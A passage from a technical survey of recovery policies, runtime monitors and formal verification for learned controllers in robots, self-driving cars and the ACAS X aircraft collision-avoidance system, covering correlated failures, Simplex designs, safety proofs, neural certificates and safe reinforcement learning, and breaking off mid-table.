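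**Perception network.** If one network turns camera images into a list of objects for the whole robot, a glass door it misses will be absent from both policies' input. The monitor uses the same list, so it predicts a clear path and never calls the recovery policy.

If both policies are trained in a simulator where every floor is dry, both learn to brake too late on a wet one. A later section covers such errors in the simulator's dynamics.

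If both policies are trained on the same recordings, and those recordings contain no wheelchairs, neither policy will have learned how wheelchairs move. Using a different network design for each policy would not change this.

Both policies can fail at the same moments if they are trained on the same incomplete definition of failure. If the designers count only collisions as failures, both policies learn that stopping in front of a fire exit is safe. So does a safety critic, the learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. Tests based on the same definition would not reveal the problem.

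A shared perception network is hard to avoid in vehicles and robots that move among people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a self-driving car has no sensor that directly measures where the road, the pedestrians and the other cars are, so it has to build a model of its surroundings with machine-learned perception. Engineers can build a guard that checks each proposed action by traditional methods, and can have great confidence in its code. But the guard checks the action by simulating it in that model, so it will approve a turn into a cyclist who is missing from the model. For the same reason, a recovery policy with a mathematical proof behind it can still steer into something that the perception network missed.

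### How often separately trained models err together

Training models separately does not prevent them from making the same errors, at least among language models, where researchers have measured the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any direct link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

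*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in 15 models answering legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

Agreement on the wrong option matters for a vote, but a recovery policy that fails in a different way from the task policy has still failed. The more relevant figure in the Colombian study is the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong. Fifteen independent models that were each right only half the time would all be wrong on about three questions in 100,000. Some of the 1.6% may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would be like having a wrong definition of failure.

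*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events cause part of any such correlation because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but they affect people too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

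These studies tested language models on questions, not controllers in emergencies, so their numbers don't carry over to robots. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that two policies fail independently just because different companies trained them. The link between accuracy and correlation is a particular concern for a recovery policy. If it holds for controllers, training both policies on more of the same data would make each fail less often, but a larger share of the remaining failures would happen together.

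### Giving the recovery side its own way of seeing

One response is to have the recovery side detect danger by a different method, which engineers call functional diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to self-driving cars. It extends an earlier system, Perception Simplex, in which a learned network drives and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

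The safety layer uses a classical geometric algorithm. It doesn't try to recognise what an obstacle is, only that something is there. Its designers proved that it will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, for example, an obstacle 30 m away must be at least half a metre tall. The rule also gives a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If the safety layer finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned network has missed, it brings the car to a full stop.

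Perception Simplex is overcautious because it also makes this full stop for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex reduces the problem by giving the safety layer one output of the learned network, the positions of the lane markings. The safety layer then brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and just releases the throttle for those in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues compared the systems in a driving simulator, with ten runs of each kind.

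| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Tests in a second simulator covered communication in the other direction. The safety layer sent the planner information about an obstacle the planner had missed, and the car got past it and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

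These results show that the safety layer can rescue the car when only the learned driver fails. They don't show how often both would fail together, because the experimenters created the fault themselves. They recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the lidar detector always had good data. The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The learned driver also uses the lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both it and the safety layer.

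Sharing the lane markings adds another link between them. Bansal and colleagues prove that it does no harm as long as lane detection works. If lane detection and the learned obstacle detector are both faulty, the risk depends on three probabilities: f₁, that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe directly; f₂, that the missed obstacle does; and f₃, that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is then

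- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned driver alone,
- f₁ for Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 91%, 10% and about 51%. In this example, sharing the lane markings removes about half of the protection but also reduces needless stops.

Bansal and colleagues consider the trade acceptable because a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway, much like a car with failed brakes. The value of the trade depends on how often the two detectors fail together. Bansal and colleagues call the detectors independent in their proof because neither uses the other's output, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. In the experiments, both detectors were outputs of one network with the same camera and lidar, so low sun could make both fail at the same time.

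A recovery system can do without learned perception if its job is narrow enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which can work with a simple sensor such as radar. Engineers can verify it for limited conditions, such as forward collisions on motorways below a certain speed. But the system brakes harshly, sometimes for no reason, and may cause a rear-end collision.

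They therefore suggest adding a third system between the main driving system and the emergency brake, with its own, simpler learned model of the surroundings. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake would stop the car hard at the last moment. The middle system would detect only an unidentified obstruction and could change lanes well before that.

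Bloomfield and Rushby expect the middle system to fail "somewhat independently" of the main one, but they accept that the benefit of diversity is hard to demonstrate or estimate in any particular case. Their design doesn't rely on such an estimate for safety. The middle system only has to reduce how often the car needs its emergency brake. If it makes the same mistake as the main system, the car should stop hard rather than crash, provided the brake covers that kind of hazard.

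## What does a proof about a recovery policy establish?

An emergency brake does so little that engineers can hope to prove it safe from every state in which it might take over. But such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. People choose the model, the requirement and the set of states, and they can get any of these wrong.

### A proof that the cart stops

The cart from the first section is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed v, and has a recovery policy that brakes at b. Its margin,

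m = d − v²/(2b),

is the distance that would be left after a full stop. While the cart brakes, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate b. The rate of change of m is therefore

−v + (2v × b)/(2b) = −v + v = 0,

so the margin stays constant. Since d equals m plus v²/(2b), and v² is never negative, d never drops below m. A cart that begins braking with a positive margin never reaches the wall, and it comes to rest exactly m metres away. From 10.5 m at 10 m/s, m is 0.5 m, the half metre left over in the earlier example.

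This proves something about braking, but in operation the task policy is in control until the monitor intervenes, and the monitor acts only once per control cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts T = 0.1 s and the task policy can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². In the worst case, it accelerates as hard as it can for the whole cycle. The cart then covers vT + AT²/2 and ends the cycle at a speed of v + AT, so braking will still work afterwards only if

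d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, the cart covers 1.01 m during the cycle and then needs 10.404 m to stop from 10.2 m/s, so it needs about 11.4 m of room instead of 10 m.

The proof for the whole system is an induction over control cycles:

1. The cart starts with a positive margin.
2. If the inequality holds, the monitor leaves the task policy in control, and the margin is still positive one cycle later.
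3. If the inequality fails, the recovery policy brakes, and the margin stays as it was.

The margin is therefore positive at every cycle. The proof holds however the task policy chooses its acceleration, even if the policy is a large neural network or a buggy program, as long as the motor cannot deliver more than 2 m/s².

That limit matters because the monitor in the first section treated the cart's speed as constant, so it would have accepted any distance over 11 m. If the task policy instead accelerates when the cart is 11.2 m from the wall, the cart is 10.19 m away at the end of the cycle, needs 10.404 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s.

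The same reasoning extends to moving obstacles. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the robot's safe distance includes its braking distance and the distance an obstacle can cover in the v/b seconds that braking takes. If a person may walk towards the cart at 1.5 m/s, the cart needs another 3 m. The paper proves "passive safety", which means that the robot never collides while it is moving, though someone could still walk into it once it has stopped. A stronger requirement is that the robot also leave the other party enough room to stop.

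### Three ways to prove a controller safe

The cart's margin comes from school physics. For other machines, engineers have to find an equivalent margin, and the main methods differ in how the search is done and how quickly the work grows.

A linear feedback controller makes a correction proportional to the error. In a simplified inverted pendulum whose only state is its lean, the lean grows by 20% per time step without correction. The controller pushes back by 40% of the lean, so 80% of the lean remains after each step. If the motor can correct at most 2° per step, the controller can make the full correction for any lean up to 5°. Every lean in that range shrinks, so the range is an invariant set.

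The proof is conservative, because it covers only leans of up to 5° and the motor can correct larger ones. At 8° the lean grows by 1.6° per step, and a motor at full power can still reduce it. Recovery becomes impossible only from 10° upwards, where the lean grows by at least as much as the motor can remove. A monitor that relied on the 5° range would take over well before it had to.

With more state variables, engineers replace the range with an ellipsoid in which some quadratic function of the state keeps decreasing. For a linear system, finding one takes little computation, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. But most machines behave linearly only near their normal operating point, and the recovery policy may take over far from it.

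**Theorem proving.** A moving machine with a computer on board is a hybrid system, because its software changes in jumps and its position changes smoothly. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain how to prove properties of such systems with a theorem prover called KeYmaera. One of their examples is a car that must stop before a sign at position S. The user writes the controller and the equations of motion as one short program, and supplies an invariant, here

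p + v²/(2B) ≤ S,

where p is the car's position and B its braking strength. This is the cart's margin in other symbols. The user and the prover then have to show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies the requirement, and that one round of control and motion preserves it.

The result holds for every value of the symbols, so a car with better brakes doesn't need a new proof. The program can also leave choices open. If it lets the controller accelerate, coast or brake under stated conditions, the proof covers every controller that keeps to those conditions.

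How the user models time can change how useful the theorem is. Quesel and colleagues begin with an event-triggered model, in which the controller acts at the moment the car reaches the edge of the safe region. Such models are often easier to prove safe than time-triggered ones, in which the controller runs at intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds. An event-triggered proof for the cart would establish that 10 m is enough at 10 m/s. The theorem would be true of the model, but a real cart whose controller runs every 0.1 s could still crash.

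The prover reduces each problem to statements about real numbers. A known procedure can settle these, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n = 3 and over four billion when n = 5. No algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems, so people often have to guide the proof. KeYmaera has nonetheless verified some substantial models fully automatically, including one of the European Train Control System.

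Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set of recoverable states, so no one has to guess it. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the worst violation of the safety requirement that would occur if the best possible controller took over from x. States with V(x) ≤ 0 are recoverable. For the cart, the best controller brakes, and V is v²/(2b) − d, the margin with its sign reversed.

The method also finds the best recovery action in each state, which is useful when there is no obvious manoeuvre like braking. But the standard computation uses a grid that grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart's two variables, 100 million for four variables, and a trillion for six.

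### Checking an aircraft's advice against a proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a recovery system for aircraft on course to collide. It gives the pilot instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Its core is a table that scores each possible piece of advice, called an advisory, in each situation. The designers computed the scores by optimising over simulated futures, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table defines more than 29 million regions in five dimensions, far too many to check directly with a theorem prover. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore first proved in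 which situations each advisory is safe, then checked whether the table gives it only in those situations.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The lowest path that obeys it is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then hold it. Every other obedient pilot flies on or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if, whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, it is more than 100 feet below the path. Jeannin and colleagues turned this picture into a formula, L, and proved it correct with KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, gives the theorem in a compact form:

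(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] no collision.

The part in square brackets describes one round of operation, and the star means that the round can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one, the pilot picks an acceleration, and the aircraft move. If some basic conditions (init) and L hold at the start, no run of this program leads to a near collision. The proof uses induction, as in the cart example, with advisories in place of brakes.

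Jeannin and colleagues extended the result to pilots who take several seconds to react. They also had to change what counted as safe. The first version required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The ACAS X engineers objected that this was too strict, because the system often starts with a mild advisory to avoid bothering pilots and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a "safeable" advisory, the counterpart of a recoverable state, as one that is safe or that a later advisory can still make safe.

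They then compared both definitions with version 13 of the real table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. The check took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and some other advisory would have passed.

Under the strict definition, about 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion states in which the system had not yet issued an advisory were counterexamples. ACAS X resolved many of these with later advisories, so much of the disagreement came from the requirement rather than the table. Under the safeable definition, there were between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on assumptions about how quickly and how hard pilots would manoeuvre. Even these are not all dangerous, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

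Some of the advice was plainly bad, though. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they are twenty seconds from their closest approach. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot follows it by levelling off at a quarter of g, the aircraft passes only about 30 feet below the intruder, unless a later advisory corrects the mistake. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and was already fixing it.

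In a safeable counterexample, a later advisory cannot correct the first. In one, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute close to an intruder that is also descending, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. If the pilot needs five seconds to respond to the first advisory and seven to respond to a second, no later advisory can prevent a near collision. An initial advisory to climb would have prevented it.

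The study established where advice is safe within a model and found many states in which the real ACAS X table departs from that advice. It did not prove ACAS X safe. The comparison covered only the states stored in the table, while the system in flight interpolates between them. It also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

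*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the last assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder chooses its own moves, possibly the worst ones for the pilot. The paper proves that the pilot still has a winning strategy from certain regions. The proof has to limit the intruder's vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

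### Verifying a neural network after training

No engineer can integrate a neural network by hand as one can for a brake. The usual approach is to train a second network as a certificate, a function that plays the part of the cart's margin, and then verify that it has the right properties. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, do this with a network V that approximates the value function of reachability analysis. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x meets the safety requirement, and let f(x) be the next state when the recovery policy is in control. For every state x, the verifier has to confirm two conditions:

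- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition keeps failures out of the certified region, and the second makes the region invariant under the recovery policy. The proof doesn't depend on how V was trained or whether it is close to the true value function. If a poor V passes the check, the only consequence is a smaller certified region.

A computer can check the conditions for all states at once because the networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and for any given pattern of on and off units the network is a linear function. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs searches these patterns for a state that breaks a condition. The certificates had two layers of 32 units, which allow about 18 billion billion patterns, so the solver can finish only by ruling out huge numbers of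 them together.

Verification takes a lot of computation, so Clement and colleagues first search for whole regions where the conditions fail, retrain V on samples from them, and call the solver only when the search stops finding failures. They tried the method on five systems. The share certified in the table is the fraction of states V covers, out of those from which the recovery policy stayed safe for 100 simulated steps.

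| System | State variables | Safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes |
| Three-joint robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes |

The shape of the safe region matters as well as the number of variables. The pole on a cart did worst because its nonlinear motion gives the safe region a curved boundary, which the box-shaped regions in the search fit badly. A monitor built on that certificate would treat more than half of the recoverable states as unsafe.

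The guarantee also depends on the model of the next state. For the recovery policy, the solver used a network that had learned the motion from data. The safety theorem assumes that this network is exact everywhere in the certified region, which no learned model is. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the second condition. If V changes by at most K per unit of change in the state, and the model's prediction is off by at most e, the stricter condition is V ≤ −Ke at the predicted next state. This requires justifying the value of e, and a later section discusses what happens when that value is wrong.

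On the racing car, the recovery policy was a linear feedback controller, written as a small network, that steered towards the middle of the free corridor. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the task policy alone collided every time, and the recovery policy alone collided four times. Using the certificate to switch between them prevented all collisions. The claim that the recovery policy is safer on average was barely true here, but the pair still did far better than either policy alone.

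Five runs is a small sample, however, and the certificate was not the only protection. The system also braked if the car's predicted state was outside the certified region, and the proof did not cover this braking.

### How far verification reaches

A proof about each decision is much easier to get than a proof about a whole journey, and the two can give very different results. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a wheeled robot around obstacles. They computed guaranteed bounds on the commands it could issue if its observations were slightly wrong. To keep this feasible, they used hidden layers only 26 units wide, and the analysis still took about 2.5 seconds per state.

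The guarantee does not extend beyond those bounds. To judge whether a state was safe, He and colleagues simulated nine sampled commands for one control interval and checked for collisions, which they call a robustness test, not a proof. In 500 trials with a physical robot, this method rated 99.2% of the states as safe, but 8% of the trials ended in a collision. Even in those trials, 91% of the states had passed. A robot can make a series of moves that each seem acceptable and still reach a state with no safe move left, and a check that looks only one interval ahead will not detect the problem until the collision is that close.

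*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the same division between single decisions and whole trajectories. Tools for single decisions are the most mature, although the problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Inexact methods can be much faster. On one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs on which a network failed, while a probabilistic method mapped about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds. The faster method is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

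Researchers do not yet have standard benchmarks for verifying whole trajectories, and most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the action of a recurrent network or a transformer depends on past observations. A verifier therefore has to consider every history that could have occurred. Marzari and colleagues list both kinds of network as open problems. They also warn that methods based on learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", because the certificate is another network that needs verifying.

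These limits matter less for the recovery policy than for the task policy. The cart's proof required only a bound on the task policy's acceleration, so the task policy can be any size. The recovery policy has to be small, have no memory, and use only a few variables, such as distance and speed. If those variables come from a camera, the proof doesn't cover the large network that interprets the image.

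### What a proof takes as given

Every proof in this section starts from assumptions of the same five kinds.

| Assumption | Cart | ACAS X advisories | Racing-car certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Not touching the wall is all that matters | Keeping 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically is enough | Staying in the corridor, at a limited angle to the path, is enough |
| Dynamics | Brakes deliver 5 m/s²; the motor adds at most 2 m/s² | The pilot obeys within a set time; the intruder flies straight | The learned model is exact; the corridor keeps its width |
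| Sensing | Distance and speed are exact | Both aircraft's positions and speeds are exact | The car's position and the free space are exact |
| Code | The program computes the inequality correctly every 0.1 s | The system issues only advisories that pass the test | The car runs the same networks that the solver checked |
| Verifier | The algebra is right | KeYmaera X and its arithmetic solver are right | The mixed-integer solver is right |

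A wrong requirement is the hardest of these to detect, because the proof still succeeds. Nobody had formally verified the standby unit on Ariane 5, but a proof that it met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification required the shutdown. A proof can therefore lower the probability of imperfection, but not to zero.

The dynamics can include how people behave. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although both had received instructions from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the accident to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. TCAS had no such proof, but the ACAS X theorem would not cover such a case either, since it applies only to pilots who follow the advisory.

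Small sensing errors can quickly use up a margin. If the cart's speedometer shows 10 m/s when the true speed is 10.5, the cart needs 12.5 m, not the 11.4 m that the monitor checks for. He et al. saw the combined effect of such errors when they moved their policy from simulation to the physical robot and collisions rose from 1.7% to 8%. They cite sensor noise and motor delays as reasons the real task was harder. The share of states rated as safe hardly changed, so the increase in collisions did not show up in the rating.

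The code on the machine differs from the model in ways that are easy to overlook. The cart's proof uses exact real numbers, but the cart's computer rounds them or may store them in too few bits, as happened on Ariane 5. The proof also doesn't apply if the program computes the right inequality but sometimes finishes late, because the 11.4 m allows for a delay of at most 0.1 s.

Finally, a proof depends on the verification software being correct. KeYmaera passes its arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica and Z3, and Jeannin and colleagues relied on Mathematica for problems with 18 variables. A bug in one of these programs could make KeYmaera accept a false theorem. That would do harm only if it hid a real flaw in the recovery policy, whereas an assumption that the floor is dry is wrong on every wet floor. For most machines, then, an extra hour is better spent measuring the brakes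 than checking the prover.

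## What can training and testing show about a learned recovery policy?

Few engineers could write a recovery policy that lets a robot arm free a jammed connector using two cameras and is also simple enough to prove safe. They can train one instead, but then their confidence in it has to come from how they trained it and how it performed in tests.

### Learning to predict failure

A learned recovery policy usually depends on a safety critic, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a critic both to train a recovery policy and to decide when it should take over, and many later researchers have built on this design or compared their own with it. The critic gives an action a in state s the score

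Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (average of Q(s′, a′)),

where c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later failures count for less.

A failed state scores 1, so with γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to cause failure on the next step scores 0.9. Another action might lead half the time to a position where the policy takes that failing action, and otherwise to permanent safety. The average of 0.9 and 0 is 0.45, so this action scores 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41.

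The critic is a neural network that starts with arbitrary scores. Training moves the score of each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation, so a high score spreads backwards from a recorded failure to the actions that led to it. The recordings therefore have to include failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues supply some before the task policy starts learning, so that it doesn't have to cause them all itself. Each step of training then goes like this:

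1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's score is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the action.
3. If the score is higher, the recovery policy acts instead. It learns to choose actions with low scores.
4. The critic and both policies learn from what happened.

In six simulated tasks, this method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best of five earlier methods. On a physical robot avoiding obstacles, it did three times as well.

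The threshold limits only the critic's estimate of risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the mechanism keeps the robot out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score. A critic trained on few wet floors may give a skid a score of only 0.02. Discounting also lowers the scores of distant failures. With γ = 0.9, a failure certain to occur 22 steps later scores just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 allows the action.

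The critic's scores can also become outdated, because the critic predicts what will happen under the current task and recovery policies together, and both keep changing. The recovery policy learns from the critic, so it can repeat the critic's mistakes. If the critic scores a dangerous action as safe, the monitor will let the task policy take it, and the recovery policy may choose it too.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) keeps the critic's target fixed by training it on a policy that acts at random, then trains the recovery policy, and only then starts on the task. But this critic predicts how often random actions would lead to failure, which may be a poor guide to how often a recovery policy trained to avoid failure would fail. The robot could also get stuck at the edge of the danger zone, with the task policy pushing it forwards and the recovery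 policy pushing it back, even after both had finished training.

### Measuring risk against the recovery policy

SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), uses a different monitor, which makes the safety of the whole system depend directly on the recovery policy. Its critic estimates the chance of failure if the system takes the task policy's proposed action a now and the recovery policy controls everything afterwards. The monitor subtracts the chance of failure if the recovery policy also chose the present action. The difference is the extra risk of letting the task policy act once more. If that risk exceeds a small threshold, η, the recovery policy takes over.

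This would have saved the weakly braked cart in the first section, which needed 25 m to stop but had a monitor that waited until 10.5 m. One more cycle at full speed adds no risk at 30 m from the wall, but at about 25 m it turns a safe stop into a certain collision, so the SAILR monitor would take over there.

A short calculation shows what this rule achieves over a run of T steps, if the estimates are exact and ignoring the discount. The run starts with the risk that the recovery policy would face if it had control from the beginning. Each action the monitor accepts raises that risk by at most η, and the recovery policy's own actions don't raise it on average. So

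P(combined system fails) ≤ P(recovery policy fails from the start) + T × η.

If the recovery policy fails in 1% of runs, η is 0.0001, and a run lasts 100 steps, the combined system fails in at most 2% of runs. This bound depends on the recovery policy only through its failure rate from ordinary starting states. The average claim, which was not enough for the weakly braked cart, is enough here because the monitor measures risk relative to the recovery policy it will use.

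The difficulty now lies in the estimates. The monitor compares two estimates, and if each can be wrong by one percentage point, an accepted action may add two points more risk than it seems to. After 50 steps, the bound would exceed 100% and no longer limit the risk.

The bound that Wagener and colleagues put first is about something else, the task policy running alone after training. During training, the task policy experiences every takeover as the end of the episode, with a penalty, so it learns to avoid actions that would trigger one. If F is the chance of failure, discounted so that later failures count for less, then

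F(trained task policy) ≤ F(recovery policy) + ε,

where ε is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one in this modified problem. Even with perfect training, the guarantee is no better than the recovery policy's own record. And for a large neural network, ε is hard to measure, because nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do.

### Training for maximal safety

If the guarantee depends on the recovery policy, it makes sense to train that policy only for safety. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with a critic that scores the recovery policy alone. In Recovery RL, the critic scores both policies together, so a risky task policy can make a state look dangerous even when the recovery policy would handle it easily, causing unnecessary takeovers. *RECREG* also counts late failures in full, which removes the problem with the discount.

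RECREG can enforce rules that depend on history. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG adds a record of progress through the rule to the state, so it can treat a violation like any other failure state.

Small risks add up over a run, so RECREG divides the total risk it may take among the steps. A total of 1% over 100 steps leaves 0.01% per step, and the monitor accepts an action only if the risk of taking it and then recovering is below that limit. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the combined system then stays within the total, whatever the task policy does. The recovery policy doesn't have to be the best possible, but it must be good enough from the starting states. The monitor must also check the risk correctly, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how it obtains its risk figures.

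| Source of the risk figures | Guarantee | When it starts to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transition probabilities | Total risk stays within the limit | From the first step of training |
| Probabilities estimated by counting transitions | The same, with high probability | After enough visits to every pair of state and action |
| A critic learned directly, with no model | Converges to a policy within the limit | Only in the limit of endless training |
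| A neural network that models images | Total risk stays within the limit if the network is accurate enough | Unknown, since nothing bounds the network's error |

"Enough visits" can be a very large number. The formula makes it proportional to

(H/ε)² × S × log(A × S/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which a bad action's consequences appear, ε is the tolerated error in the risk, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong. For a small grid world with H = 10, ε = 0.01, 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 900 million visits per pair, before a constant factor. The pairs include dangerous ones, such as stepping towards a cliff edge, so the robot would have to practise the actions that the monitor is meant to prevent.

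This figure is a worst case, and the experimental results were much better. In a set of small simulated worlds, the learned versions reached the required safety probability in almost every case, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger worlds. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the method to camera images with a learned model that predicts what happens next, and it also kept violations low. But in that setting the evidence comes from the experiments, because nobody can check the theorem's condition.

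### Learning recovery from stored data

Practising recovery on a physical robot means repeatedly bringing it close to failure and trying actions that may not work. *SEVI*, which calls the recovery policy when either the estimated risk or its uncertainty is too high, avoids such practice because it can damage the robot. Its recovery policy instead learned from recordings of a human operator steering the robot back from near-failures by remote control. It used 200 recordings for the physical robot and 150 for each of two simulated tasks.

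Training pushes this policy towards actions with low critic scores and towards the operator's actions. Imitating the operator gives some protection against critic errors, because it favours actions that a person chose in a similar situation. But 200 recordings can cover only some of the situations that require recovery.

The physical task was to plug a USB connector into a slot without hitting the motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions. Without a recovery policy, the standard learning system caused an average of 56 unsafe events per session. Adding a recovery policy triggered by an ordinary critic cut the average to 35. *SEVI* used the same recovery policy with a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty, and averaged 15. Roughly half of the improvement came from changing only the critic.

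The critic detected 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions, but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. They present the method as a practical way to reduce unsafe events and state that it gives no formal guarantee.

### How an unreliable recovery policy can prevent most falls

Of these studies, *SafeExplorer* tests learned recovery policies in the most detail, though only in simulation. The only task of its recovery policies is to return a robot to a stable upright position. They take over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a region around that position.

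One of the robots, the four-legged Ant, fell 37,600 times on average while learning to run using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no recovery policy. With SafeExplorer, it fell 866 times on average, 43 times fewer. Yet Ant's recovery policy was poor. When the researchers replayed it from all 16,366 takeover states in one training run, 8.7% of the recoveries ended in a fall.

The two results are compatible because the number of falls depends on both how often the robot needs rescuing and how often a rescue fails. A failure rate of 8.7% over 16,366 takeovers gives about 1,400 falls. Even if every recovery in that run had failed, the robot would have fallen fewer times than it did on average with PPO. Takeovers were rare because the task policy learned to avoid situations that required them, partly by imitating the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

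A version without this imitation had 35,150 takeovers, and 29.6% of its recoveries failed, which gives about 10,400 falls. Two other methods, adapted from earlier work including Recovery RL, used the same recovery policy and the same takeover rule but averaged more than 50,000 falls, more than with no recovery policy at all. So the 43-fold drop is a result for one complete system and doesn't show that the recovery policy is reliable, since the same policy can increase falls in another system.

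The count of 866 falls also excludes the 17,723 that happened while the recovery policy for Ant was learning. If all of these count against a single training run, the reduction shrinks from 43-fold to twofold. If 40 runs share the same recovery policy, the reduction is 29-fold. These early falls do almost no harm in a simulator, but they would be a serious problem on a physical robot.

An experiment with Walker2D, a two-legged robot, provides a more direct test. The researchers let the robot walk without help and saved its state at 200 points where a monitor would have taken over. When left alone, it went on to fall in 88% to 97% of such cases, usually within 20 steps. They then measured how many of these falls each of three recovery policies could prevent, and trained a new task policy with each one.

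| Recovery policy | Falls prevented in the test | Falls during task training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 | 848 |
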